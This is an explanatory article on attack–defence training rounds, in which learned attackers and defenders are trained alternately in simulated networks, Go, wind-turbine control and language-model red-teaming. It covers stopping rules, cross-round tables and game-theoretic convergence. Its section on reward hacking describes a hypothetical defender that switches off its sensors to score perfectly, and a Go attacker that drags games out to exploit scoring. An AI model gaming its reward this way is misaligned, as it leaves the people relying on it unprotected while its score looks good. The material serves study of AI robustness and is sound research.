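# Attack–defence training rounds in simulation as a test of defensive AI policies

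## What is an attack–defence curriculum, and what is it for?

An attack–defence curriculum trains and tests an automated defender by setting a second learning program against it. Researchers freeze the defender and train an attacker to beat it. Then they freeze the attacker, retrain the defender until it can handle the attacks, and train another attacker against the improved version. Each round consists of one attacker phase and the defender phase that follows, and the rounds continue until the scores stop changing much. Researchers have run versions of this in simulated sports, board games, simulated computer networks and language models, usually under other names.

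### A defender on a small network

MiniCAGE, for example, is a research simulator of a small office network. The network has thirteen machines in three sections: staff computers, company servers, and an operations section that includes one critical server. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 papers on reinforcement learning in security, uses this simulator. An attacker tries to reach the critical server and a defender tries to stop it. On its turn, the attacker can scan for machines, break into one, gain fuller control of a machine it already holds, or disrupt it. The defender can remove a suspicious program or restore a machine from a clean copy, which carries a penalty even if the machine was healthy.

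The defender has to work from incomplete evidence. In CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE competitions in automated network defence, the defender receives a fixed set of bits for each machine. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes a third program, alongside the attacker and defender, that imitates ordinary users, whose activity sets off false alarms.

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the defender uses to choose its next action from what it observes. The reward is a number that the simulator returns after each turn to measure how well the defender is doing. In the CAGE task that *Beyond CAGE* examines, the simulator only deducts points, so the best possible total is zero, which means that the attacker gained no foothold and the defender never restored a machine.

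Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The network begins with more or less random choices and plays a batch of episodes, an episode being one complete simulated incident. The learning algorithm then makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, and less likely if they led to less, and the adjusted network plays another batch. What the algorithm tries to maximise is the expected discounted sum

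E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀ is the reward on the opening turn, r₁ the reward on the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Nobody tells the network what an intrusion looks like. It has only its observations and the number.

### What a score against a scripted attacker leaves out

That expected sum depends on who is attacking. Let V(d, a) be the average total reward that defender d earns against attacker a. Network-defence benchmarks typically supply a scripted attacker, a program that follows fixed rules and never learns, so a published score is V(d, a₀) for one script a₀. Someone protecting a real network cares about something closer to the minimum of V(d, a) over all the attackers they might face. Training against a₀ raises the published score but may not raise that minimum.

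In MiniCAGE, a defender's worst score can improve substantially while its average barely changes. MiniCAGE has two scripted attackers. One heads straight for the critical server, while the other tries to take over the whole network on the way. McFadden and colleagues trained a defender against the direct attacker, and it scored −19.0 against that attacker and −104.1 against the other. Training against both raised the worse score to −79.2, but the average across the two attackers rose only from −61.4 to −60.2.

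Part of the explanation is that a defender can do well against a predictable attacker by memorising its behaviour. In *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, Hammar and Stadler (2020) inspected the policies learned in a very small simulated network and found that the defender had learned the scripted attacker's pattern and reinforced whatever it was likely to attack next. This works well against that script, but the learned policies were also mostly deterministic, and an attacker that can learn will find its way around a defender that always does the same thing in the same situation. Even so, researchers still evaluate learned network defenders almost exclusively against static, scripted attackers, according to *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026).

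The remedy is to replace the script with an attacker trained to beat this particular defender. Freezing the defender makes this manageable. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that once one player's policy is fixed, a two-player game becomes an ordinary one-player learning problem. The next state of the network depends on the current state s, the attacker's action a and the defender's action. If the defender's action comes from a fixed policy, then the next state depends (up to chance) only on s and a. The defender is now part of the attacker's environment, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the attacker. The attacker only has to play against the defender many times, without seeing inside its policy.

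Learned attackers tend to find weaknesses that scripted attackers miss. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026), every learned attacker pushed the defender's reward significantly below its level against fixed attackers. Learned attackers can also find weaknesses that nobody would think to script. Gleave and colleagues' attackers beat capable simulated humanoids by lying on the ground in odd positions.

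Researchers repeat the exercise because a defender retrained against one attacker may have learned only how to beat that attacker, which is the original problem again with a more capable opponent. Gleave and colleagues saw this happen. Retraining stopped the attacker they had used, but a new attacker trained against the retrained defender found a different way to win. The hope is that each further round removes a type of weakness and leaves the remaining ones harder to find. This isn't guaranteed, since a defender can also lose defences it learned earlier as it learns new ones.

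### Reward hacking and brittle shortcuts

When an attacker beats a defender that had an excellent training score, the reward may have been wrong, or the training experience may have been too narrow. Both faults can produce similar scores, but they need different fixes.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward as written without achieving what it was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, under which hacking occurs when optimising a proxy reward, which the designers wrote down, leads to poor results on the true reward, which expresses what they wanted. On the office network, suppose the designers deduct a point for every turn on which a sensor reports an intruder. The defender learns to switch the sensors off, which gives it a perfect score but leaves the intruder free to move through the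 network.

A brittle shortcut is a rule that works only because of some regularity in the training opponents or the simulator, and fails without it. Suppose the designers fix their mistake by deducting a point for every machine the intruder actually controls, which the simulator records. In training, the scripted intruder always reaches the company servers on turn ten, so the defender learns to restore them on turn eleven, whatever the alerts show. It scores very well against that intruder but fails to remove one that arrives on turn fifteen.

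One way to tell a hacked reward from a brittle shortcut is to compute the reward for a recording of the failure. The defender that switched off the sensors still gets full reward while the intruder roams. The defender with the turn-eleven habit gets a very low reward, so training would have discouraged the habit if it had ever included a late arrival. More varied opponents can therefore fix a brittle shortcut. They help much less with a hacked reward and can even make it worse, because an attacker rewarded for lowering the defender's written score will learn to trip sensors instead of stealing anything. Both sides then get better at changing the score rather than at stealing or preventing theft.

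The literature doesn't use these terms consistently. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as an image classifier recognising cows by the grass around them. The paper also counts reward hacking as a shortcut, which makes sense in a discussion of unintended solutions in general but obscures the fact that the two problems have different remedies.

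In AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes specification gaming, where the specification is flawed, from goal misgeneralization, where a system learns an unintended goal that happened to fit its training data. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert that already knew the order. When the agent was later paired with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, it kept following the partner and losing points, even though the reward had been correct throughout. Shah and colleagues use the term only where the agent remains competent but pursues the wrong goal, whereas a defender that relies on a brittle shortcut may simply stop performing competently.

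A policy that exploits a flaw in the simulator is hard to classify as either reward hacking or a brittle shortcut. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour in *AI Finds A Way*. They distinguish systems that game the training signal from systems that break the intended limits of their environment, but acknowledge that these categories overlap. McFadden and colleagues use "reward hacking" for the exploitation of modelling flaws too. When the reward is sound but the policy depends on a quirk of the simulated world, such as the defender always moving before the attacker, "brittle shortcut" seems the better term, because changing the quirk is enough to expose the fault.

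### Why the rounds take place in a simulator

A defender early in training acts almost at random and would repeatedly wipe healthy machines. An attacker in training needs many break-in attempts, both successful and failed. Neither is acceptable on a working network. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, state that an agent cannot train against live intrusions on such a network. They know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning, so nearly all the support for training defenders this way comes from simulation and experiments with small test networks.

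Simulated attempts also take little time and computing power. Each of Gleave and colleagues' attackers trained for 20 million time steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attempts are repeatable because a researcher can fix the random seeds to test two defenders under the same simulated conditions, and can run a saved attacker against any later version of the defender. A change in the result then reflects a change in the defender rather than luck.

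The drawback is that every result is specific to the simulator. Rice and colleagues found that CAGE 4, the current benchmark for teams of learned network defenders, deducts a point for each order to restore a machine, a penalty missing from the reward tables in its documentation. This penalty accounted for 41.4% of the points lost by one of the two standard reference defenders. A low score may therefore partly reflect frequent restores rather than successful intrusions.

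### Hardening a defender and measuring one

The rounds can be used to harden a defender or to measure how well it holds up. Hardening produces a stronger defender by training it to repair the weaknesses that attackers expose. For measurement, the defender can stay unchanged, and the result is a number showing how much damage an attacker trained specifically against it can do.

That number may understate the defender's weakness, because training only approximates the best possible attacker. The defender's true worst case is at least as bad as the worst result anyone has found. Gleave and colleagues describe this in terms of exploitability, which is how much worse a policy does against its worst opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. A trained attacker gives a lower bound on exploitability. If it wins,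 the weakness is real, at least in the simulator. If it loses, the defender may be strong, or the attacker may have had too little training or got stuck on a poor strategy, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of the humanoid work, recommends using trained attackers to test safety-critical policies and applying the retraining defence iteratively. These two uses interfere with each other because a defender adapts to the attackers it trains against, which makes those attackers a poor test of it afterwards. A fair test needs a new attacker trained against the finished defender.

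### Names and origin

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) observed in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* that an opponent of about one's own strength always sets a task of about the right difficulty. Two learners that improve together therefore give each other a graded series of tasks that no human has to write, which is why the training is called a curriculum. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) calls such series autocurricula.

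Most of the other names describe which opponents a learner trains against. "Self-play" is the loosest term. It covers a program that plays copies of itself, and also a separate attacker and defender that learn by playing each other, often at the same time. Game theory has stricter terms, and *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) showed that several of them are special cases of one scheme, policy-space response oracles. In that scheme, each side keeps a growing collection of saved policies and trains each new policy against some mixture of the other side's collection, and the method's name depends on which mixture is used.

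| Name | What each new policy trains against |
|---|---|
| Independent reinforcement learning | The opponent's current policy, while that policy is still learning |
| Iterated best response | The opponent's latest finished policy |
| Fictitious play | An even mixture of the opponent's earlier policies |
| Double oracle | The opponent's part of an equilibrium among the policies saved so far |
| Policy-space response oracles | Any mixture, according to a rule that the researcher picks |

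In its simplest form, an attack–defence curriculum is iterated best response with a long learning run in place of each exact best response. Security researchers call the attackers red agents and the defenders blue agents, while Gleave and colleagues call them adversaries and victims. "Iterated adversarial training" and "co-training" usually mean much the same alternating procedure. *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (2025) uses the term "iterative defense-attack training" and applies the procedure to models that handle images as well as text.

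Improvement through competition is a much older idea than deep learning. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* traces it to 1990s work in which simulated creatures evolved against one another, and to a 1995 backgammon program that learned by self-play. Self-play then produced the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. In 2017, Bansal and colleagues applied the approach to simulated bodies that wrestled, blocked each other's way and took penalty kicks. The same year, Lanctot and colleagues warned that policies that learn together can overfit to one another and do badly with other policies.

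This training method became a test in 2019, when Gleave and colleagues froze the agents that Bansal's group had released and trained attackers solely to find ways to beat them. A team that again included Gleave later did the same to a Go program stronger than any human player. Hammar and Stadler brought self-play to network intrusion in 2020, in what they believed was the first study of its kind in network security. By 2026 McFadden and colleagues were recommending that designers of learned security systems update attacker and defender alternately or concurrently where appropriate, then test the result against strategies it has not faced before.

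## How are the rounds run?

In the outline below, D is a defender, A is an attacker, and the number in brackets is the round that produced that policy.

```
 1. Train a defender D[0] in the usual way.
 2. For each round n = 1, 2, 3, ...
 3.     Freeze D[n-1].
 4.     Train an attacker A[n] against it, starting from A[n-1]
        or from scratch.
 5.     Stop when A[n] meets the attacker's stopping rule. Save A[n].
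 6.     Freeze A[n].
 7.     Train a defender D[n], starting from D[n-1], on a mixture of
        attacked episodes (A[n] and some earlier attackers)
        and ordinary episodes.
 8.     Stop when D[n] meets the defender's stopping rule. Save D[n].
 9.     Play every saved attacker against every saved defender.
10.     Leave the loop if the results have stopped changing
        or the budget has run out.
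11. Freeze the last defender and train several fresh attackers against it.
```

Lines 4 to 8 leave many choices to the researcher. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account of these choices. They ran nine rounds with the Go program KataGo and reported the settings that failed as well as those that worked. KataGo searches ahead before each move, so they could make it weaker or stronger by changing how much it searched.

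### Where each side starts

An attacker can begin a round as a copy of the previous attacker or with random weights. A copy can already beat an earlier version of the defender, so it needs less training, but it tends to stay close to the previous attacker's strategy. The attackers in all nine Go rounds used variations of a single type of attack. Starting from random weights gives a better chance of finding a different attack, but it takes more training and may not find any.

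Training the attacker from scratch each round is practical when the attacker is small. In *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping–Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution*, Bagunu (2026) simulated a system in which two parties create a secret key and watch its error rate for signs of an eavesdropper. The eavesdropper's policy was a lookup table rather than a neural network, and Bagunu trained a new one every round for 10,000 episodes.

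To get more varied attacks, Tseng and colleagues started some attackers from an early checkpoint, a copy saved before the original attacker had settled on its strategy. One found a new kind of attack, while another returned to a variation of the old one. An attacker that started from the defender's own weights did not improve during 50 million training steps.

The defender normally continues training from its previous version, since relearning the whole task each round would be wasteful. However, large updates can erase what it has already learned. Tseng and colleagues saw a big initial drop in playing strength at KataGo's default learning rate, which sets the size of each update, so they cut the rate tenfold.

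### Ordinary episodes and old attackers

If every training episode contains an attack, a defender can score well by treating everything as an attack. Bagunu's defender, which decided when to abort a key exchange, earned 10 points for aborting an exchange under attack and lost 10 for aborting an honest one. Without honest exchanges in training, it could have maximised its reward by aborting every time, so Bagunu made half of the episodes honest. Similarly, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, mixed harmless requests into a language model's training to stop it from refusing everything.

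In Go, the defender can lose general skill, though there are no false alarms. In preliminary experiments, Tseng and colleagues varied the share of ordinary training data between 25% and 99%. The defender often became much weaker against its original self when the share was 80% or less, and it learned to beat the attacker more slowly when the share was 95% or more. They chose 90%, which required 82% of the games to be ordinary, because the program plays both sides of an ordinary game and gets twice as many training moves from it.

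Other researchers have used far smaller shares of ordinary examples. *CoER* (2026), which trains AI agents to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, uses about 25%. The right share depends on the task, and researchers can find it by trying several and measuring both ordinary performance and resistance to attack.

The attacked episodes also need some variety. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for two simulated wind turbines while an attacker falsified its sensor readings. In one version, each controller trained only against the latest attacker, with no ordinary episodes. The controller from round 6 could no longer cope with ordinary sensor noise, and the one from round 9 did badly even when its sensors were accurate.

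Quick and colleagues also tried drawing opponents evenly from all the attackers so far. But the newest attacker, which exposes the current weakness, then appears in a smaller share of the episodes each round, falling to about a tenth by the tenth round. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by reserving half of the episodes for the latest opponent. The other half go to a pool of saved opponents, with more episodes for the difficult ones.

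Tseng and colleagues accidentally kept old attacks in the training data because their store of recent games was large enough to hold those from every earlier round. This probably helps explain why each defender still did well against all earlier attackers.

### Giving the attacker enough to learn from

An attacker that never succeeds learns very little, because if all its attempts earn the same low reward, the learning algorithm has no basis for favouring one action over another. The defender's score then climbs against an opponent that poses no threat. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents*, Shahid and colleagues (2025) simulated a server on which a break-in took at least 300 requests. The defender's reward rose steeply within the first 200 episodes, while the attacker's stayed deeply negative.

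Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the same imbalance between language models. When both sides started untrained, the defender dominated because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. They therefore trained the attacker alone first. Leaving out this stage raised the attack success rate against the final defender from 21.8% to 32.1% on one set of disguised harmful requests, although the three runs without it varied widely. *CoER* instead first trains its attacker to imitate 3,995 successful attack conversations that other models had produced.

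Another approach is to begin with a weaker defender. Tseng and colleagues started KataGo with very little search and allowed it more whenever the attacker's win rate passed a threshold. The threshold was usually 75%, rising to 90% once the defender searched so much that each game took a lot of computation. Each increase in the defender's strength has to be small. In round 4 they moved from a partly trained defender to the finished one with moderate search, and the attacker won only 3% of its games, with no sign of improvement. Restarting against the finished defender worked better when that defender used almost no search. They concluded they could probably have skipped the partly trained defender and saved 420 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day).

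Attack usually needs much more computing power than defence. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 5,114 GPU-days for attackers and 282 for defenders, a ratio of about 18 to 1. Their defenders quickly learned to beat a frozen attacker, but each new attacker had to find a weakness the defender had not yet repaired. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), each round has two training runs for the attacker and one for the defender. The defender's run happens only if the attacks have produced at least four successful examples.

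If the attacker gets too little training, the defender practises against attacks it can already stop, and the round looks like a success. Tseng and colleagues limited several later attackers to save compute and were unsure whether training against such weak opponents taught the defender anything useful. Too little training for the defender is easier to notice because the old attack still works, so the next attacker can succeed without finding a new one.

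### When to stop

A training phase can end when the win rate goes flat, when it reaches a target, or when the budget runs out.

Ending a round when the win rate levels off works well for the defender, which tends to improve quickly and then plateau. But a flat win rate doesn't show whether the learner has reached its best or is stuck. The original attacker against KataGo made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked. The win rate may also stay flat because the test is too easy to register further progress. During the last round of defence, KataGo's win rate stayed at around 97% with its normal amount of training search but rose from 49% to 74% with very little search.

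If training stops when the attacker reaches a target win rate, the result shows that the attacker can beat the defender at least that often, and the amount of training needed indicates how hard the defender was to beat. It remains unknown how much better the attacker could have become with more training, so two defenders that each lost 75% of games when training stopped may have very different worst cases.

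A fixed budget makes runs easier to compare and guarantees that they end. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, stopped every run after 48 hours or 1,000 training steps, whichever came first. However, a fixed budget doesn't show what would have happened with more training. Tseng and colleagues planned to stop training their seventh attacker at 200 million steps, but its win rate began to rise noticeably faster at 190 million, so they let it continue. If they had set the limit at 180 million, the defender would have looked stronger than it was.

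Most attackers need both a target and a budget, because some never reach the target. Recording which limit ended each phase is useful, because a defender that lasted until the budget ran out has passed a different test from one whose attacker stopped improving early.

The researcher also has to choose which checkpoint to save. Win rates fluctuate during training, so the highest win rate may be partly due to luck. Tseng and colleagues preferred defenders from stable periods, when the checkpoints just before and after also did well.

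The whole loop also needs a stopping rule. Bagunu counted a run as settled if the standard deviation of its detection rate over the last three rounds was below 5 percentage points. In one condition, all five of the five-round runs passed this test. But when Bagunu ran the same condition for twenty rounds, the standard deviation over the last ten rounds averaged about 16 points, so three stable rounds are weak evidence that a run has settled.

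### Alternating, simultaneous and population training

In strict alternation, each side trains against a frozen opponent. This makes training more stable and leaves a clear record of which attacker trained against which defender. It is slower, because each side has to wait for the other to finish, and each side can spend a long phase specialising against one opponent.

In simultaneous training, both sides learn from the same episodes. Paulus and colleagues prefer it because they consider alternation inefficient and potentially unstable. Its drawback is that each side's opponent changes while that side is learning. They reduced this problem by generating the training conversations with a running average of each model's recent weights. Without the averaging, the success rate of attacks against the defender on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from 4.7% to 19.9%.

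Paulus and colleagues also compared their method with training against an attacker that had learned the required output format but not how to attack better. The defender trained against that attacker did worse on most measures, which supports training the attacker but doesn't show that simultaneous training beats alternation. Bullwinkel and colleagues came closer to testing that by comparing switching sides every ten steps with switching after every step, which is nearly simultaneous. The average attack success rate on HarmBench was 4.9% when they switched every ten steps and 6.0% when they switched every step, but with only three runs of each, a gap that small could easily be chance.

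Population training uses several opponents at once. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) trains n opponents, each starting from different random weights, against a frozen defender, then trains the defender against all of them. Since every opponent gets as much training as the defender, the total amount of training is n + 1 times that of the defender alone.

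The benefit of training a defender against a population of opponents depends on the game. In a simple game of laser tag, a population of 80 nearly doubled the amount of training that a new attacker needed to outperform the defender. In a game where players reach or guard a landmark, two opponents worked as well as sixteen. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the second game has only a few broad strategies, which a small population can cover.

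Training a population takes fewer resources when its members share most of their weights. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained four attackers and four defenders on a code-review task, all built on the same frozen language model. Each added its own small set of weights, about 0.1% of the model's size. The two sides still trained alternately, and every 50 rounds a tournament replaced the weakest member. On unfamiliar software, where guessing would score 50%, the best defender from a population scored 62.5%, compared with 61.4% for a single attacker–defender pair given the same amount of training. A different way of assigning credit within the population raised the score to 64.8%, so the population by itself accounted for only about a third of the total gain over the single pair.

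Quick and colleagues used one simulator to compare three methods: alternating training against the latest attacker, alternating training against a pool of attackers, and simultaneous training. Their best controller came from the first method. Its worst result was a power gain of about 8% over turbines that don't steer, while a controller trained only on random sensor noise lost 39%. These results aren't enough to rank the methods. Quick and colleagues warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results, and the simultaneous method ran on one copy of the simulator while the others ran on six.

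### Reading a cross-round table

Because both sides change during training, the score from their latest pairing can fail to show that they have improved. In Pahwa and colleagues' experiment, the attackers' success against the current defenders stayed roughly level throughout training. Against opponents frozen at the start, however, the attackers' success rose from 0.19 to 0.37 and the defenders' accuracy rose from 62% to 89%.

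A cross-round table gives the result of every saved attacker against every saved defender. The two tables below show invented attack success rates in per cent. Attacker A1 trained against defender D0, then D1 trained against A1, A2 against D1, D2 against A2, and A3 against D2.

*Steady progress*

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D0** | 90 | 92 | 91 |
| **D1** | 10 | 70 | 75 |
| **D2** | 8 | 12 | 45 |

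The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows each attacker against the defender it trained to beat. It falls from 90 to 70 to 45, so each new defender was harder to beat than the last. A general decline in the attackers doesn't explain the fall, because the top row shows that A3 beats the original defender as often as A1 did. The cells below the diagonal show defenders against attackers from rounds they have already been through. They are all low, so D2 learned to stop A2 and can still stop A1.

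*A forgotten attack*

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D0** | 90 | 92 | 91 |
| **D1** | 10 | 70 | 75 |
| **D2** | 85 | 12 | 45 |

Only the bottom-left cell has changed. D2 has learned to stop A2 but lost its defence against A1, which now succeeds 85% of the time. A researcher who looked only at the diagonal would see the same steady improvement in both tables. The second table also shows that A3 was a poor test of D2, because it succeeded only 45% of the time, while A1, which was already in storage, would have succeeded 85% of the time. The remedy is to put A1 back into the defender's training mixture.

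The worst entry in a defender's row is a better measure of security than the row's average. In the second table, D2 has a better average than D1 (47 against 52), but its worst entry is 85, compared with 75 for D1. Each cell also needs enough episodes to be reliable. With 100 episodes, the estimate of a true 50% success rate has a standard error of 5 points, so small differences between cells could be due to chance. Adding a column for ordinary episodes, as Quick and colleagues did, shows any loss of normal skill in the same table.

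### Testing with fresh attackers

Low attacker success rates throughout the table can't show that the defender is secure, because it has already adapted to nearly all of those attackers. If each attacker began as a copy of the previous one, they probably also miss the same weaknesses. The last KataGo defender beat every attacker it had trained against, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute then won 81% of its games against that defender.

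The fresh attacker should start from weights that were not used in the loop, have no access to the earlier defenders, and have a large enough budget for a real chance of success. The defender should run with the settings it would have in use, because they can change the result. The attacker that won 81% of games against KataGo won only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much.

Testing a defender against one freshly trained attacker isn't enough, because the result can depend heavily on the attacker's random seed. Bagunu froze a single defender and trained five attackers against it that differed only in their seeds, then repeated this in other conditions. The standard deviation of the detection rate ranged from 8 to 39 percentage points. In the most variable condition, the average detection rate was 23%. That average and spread imply that the defender caught one attacker in roughly three-quarters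 of episodes or more, and the other four in no more than about a tenth on average. A researcher who trained only the attacker that was usually caught would have judged the defender fairly safe. The result to report is the worst one, along with the spread and the number of attackers.

### What to record besides reward

Reward combines several outcomes in one number, so it helps to record each outcome separately. Bagunu recorded how often the defender caught the eavesdropper and how much of the secret key remained usable. An eavesdropper that attacks at a constant rate just below the alarm threshold can escape detection, but it causes so many errors that almost no usable key is left. If the researcher recorded only the detection rate, this attack would look like a serious breach.

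The record for every defender should include its performance on ordinary episodes. Paulus and colleagues measured general ability and refusal of harmless requests as well as attack success, because a language model can become harder to attack simply by becoming less useful.

How episodes end can reveal an attacker that is exploiting the scoring. One of Tseng and colleagues' attackers learned to prolong games until they reached the move limit, when the program scored the unfinished board. The researchers were concerned that it could win this way from positions it would lose if play continued, a problem that the win rate alone would not have revealed. Counting these games as losses for the attacker reduced the share of games that reached the limit from 59% to 22%, and a heavier penalty reduced it to zero.

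The amount of training behind each attack also matters. Czempin and Gleave measure robustness by how many training steps a new attacker needs to outperform the defender, so they can detect an improvement even when every defender eventually loses. Some opponents should stay fixed and outside the training loop. Pahwa and colleagues found that a defender's training reward keeps rising after its attacker has stopped improving, so they measured progress against earlier opponents and an attacker that took no part in training.

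## When do the rounds settle, and what can a plateau mean?

The rounds may never settle, even in a game with two choices on each side. Suppose a defender can guard only one of two sites, A or B, and an attacker chooses one to attack without seeing which is guarded. The defender loses 3 if A is attacked unguarded, 1 if B is attacked unguarded, and nothing if the attacked site is guarded. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses, so the game is zero-sum.

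| Defender's loss | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Guard B** | 3 | 0 |

### Why alternating best responses cycle

Suppose the defender starts by guarding A. The attacker's best response is to attack B, and the defender responds by guarding B. In the next round the attacker switches to A, and the defender goes back to guarding A. The defender is back where it started after two rounds, so the cycle repeats. More training in each phase wouldn't change this, because every response is already the best one available.

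The defender could make itself harder to exploit by choosing at random, but training against a frozen opponent doesn't reward it for doing so. A random policy earns an average of what its possible choices earn, which can't exceed what the best choice earns. Each phase therefore tends to produce a predictable policy that the next opponent can exploit.

Best responses cycle here because the defender cannot use both defences at once. If it could see where the attacker was heading before moving, one policy would stop both attacks and the rounds would not cycle this way. A defender that forgets an old defence while learning a new one can also produce this pattern.

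### The equilibrium and exploitability

Let p be the probability that the defender guards A. An attack on A then costs 3(1 − p) on average, and an attack on B costs p. The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the defender's worst case is smallest where the two are equal:

3(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 3/4.

The expected loss is then 0.75 whichever site the attacker chooses. If the attacker chooses A with probability q, the expected loss is 1 − q when the defender guards A and 3q when the defender guards B. These are equal at q = 1/4, where the loss is again 0.75. Neither side can gain by changing alone, so this pair of mixtures is the equilibrium. The attacker attacks the more valuable site only a quarter of the time because the defender usually guards it.

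Let L(d, a) be the expected loss of defender d against attacker a, which is the reward V(d, a) with its sign reversed, and let v be the loss at equilibrium. The exploitability of a defender is

max over a of L(d, a) − v.

Always guarding A has a worst-case loss of 1, so its exploitability is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Always guarding B has a worst-case loss of 3, so its exploitability is 2.25. The alternating rounds therefore switch between a fairly good defender and one that is nine times as exploitable. Each defender has a loss of zero at the end of its own training phase, and which one the researcher keeps depends on whether the budget runs out after an even or an odd number of rounds.

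In a large game nobody knows v, so researchers often measure a pair of strategies instead. They add up what each side could gain by switching to its best response, which comes to

max over a′ of L(d, a′) − min over d′ of L(d′, a).

This sum is the duality gap. For a defender that always guards A and an attacker that always attacks B, it is 1 − 0 = 1. The defender's exploitability contributes 0.25 and the attacker's predictability 0.75. Published figures aren't always comparable, because "exploitability" has several uses. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Policy Space Response Oracles*, that it often means this sum in zero-sum games. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, use it for the larger of the two sides' possible gains.

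### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1949, each side responds to the average of all its opponent's past play. In an attack–defence curriculum, this means training each new policy against an even mixture of the other side's saved policies, as Quick and colleagues did in one version of their wind-turbine experiment.

If both sides in the two-site game choose A at the first step and whenever their options are tied, the defender guards A until attacks on B are common enough to justify switching, then guards B until attacks on A catch up. The table shows successive turning points.

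| Steps played | Share of steps spent guarding A | Worst-case loss of that mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.5% | 1.13 |
| 29 | 89.7% | 0.90 |
| 38 | 68.4% | 0.95 |
| 85 | 85.9% | 0.86 |
| 103 | 70.9% | 0.87 |

The share swings around 75% by smaller and smaller amounts. But the defender's latest choice never stops switching between A and B, and the runs of each get longer. Anyone who trains this way and deploys only the last defender gets one that always guards the same site. To get the benefit of the average, they have to deploy the mixture, for example by picking a saved defender at random for each episode.

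Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages approach an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices. The guarantee doesn't extend to other games, and in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a variation on rock-paper-scissors, described in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), in which fictitious play never converges. Many network-defence tasks fall outside Robinson's result because the defender loses points for restoring a healthy machine while the attacker gains nothing.

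Even where convergence is certain, it can be very slow, but the two-site game is a fast case. If the defender's choice is labelled by the site left open, only matching choices produce a payoff. For games of this form, *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) proves that the duality gap after t steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, provided each side has a fixed rule for ties. At that rate, halving the gap takes about four times as many steps.

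Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that every zero-sum game converges this quickly. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) disproved this with a game of ten choices per side and no ties after the opening step, in which the gap shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then showed that the slowdown has no limit. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 choices per side in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k). With 76 choices per side, k is 8, and halving the gap takes about 256 times as many steps. The gap in such a game could look flat over any run of practical length while still shrinking.

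### Double oracle

Double oracle also keeps every past policy, but it calculates how much weight each should have. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced it for a robot that had to cross a room while an adversary placed sensors to watch it. At each step, the researcher solves the small game formed by the saved attackers and defenders. Each side then computes a best response to the other's equilibrium mixture and adds it to its collection. The process stops when neither side can find an improvement.

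Here is a run on the two-site game in which each side begins with one saved policy.

| Step | Saved defenders | Saved attackers | Equilibrium of the small game | New policy | Bounds on v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guard A | Attack A | Guard A, attack A | Attack B | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | Guard A | Attack A, attack B | Guard A, attack B | Guard B | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | Guard A, guard B | Attack A, attack B | Guard A with probability 3/4, attack A with probability 1/4 | None | 0.75 to 0.75 |

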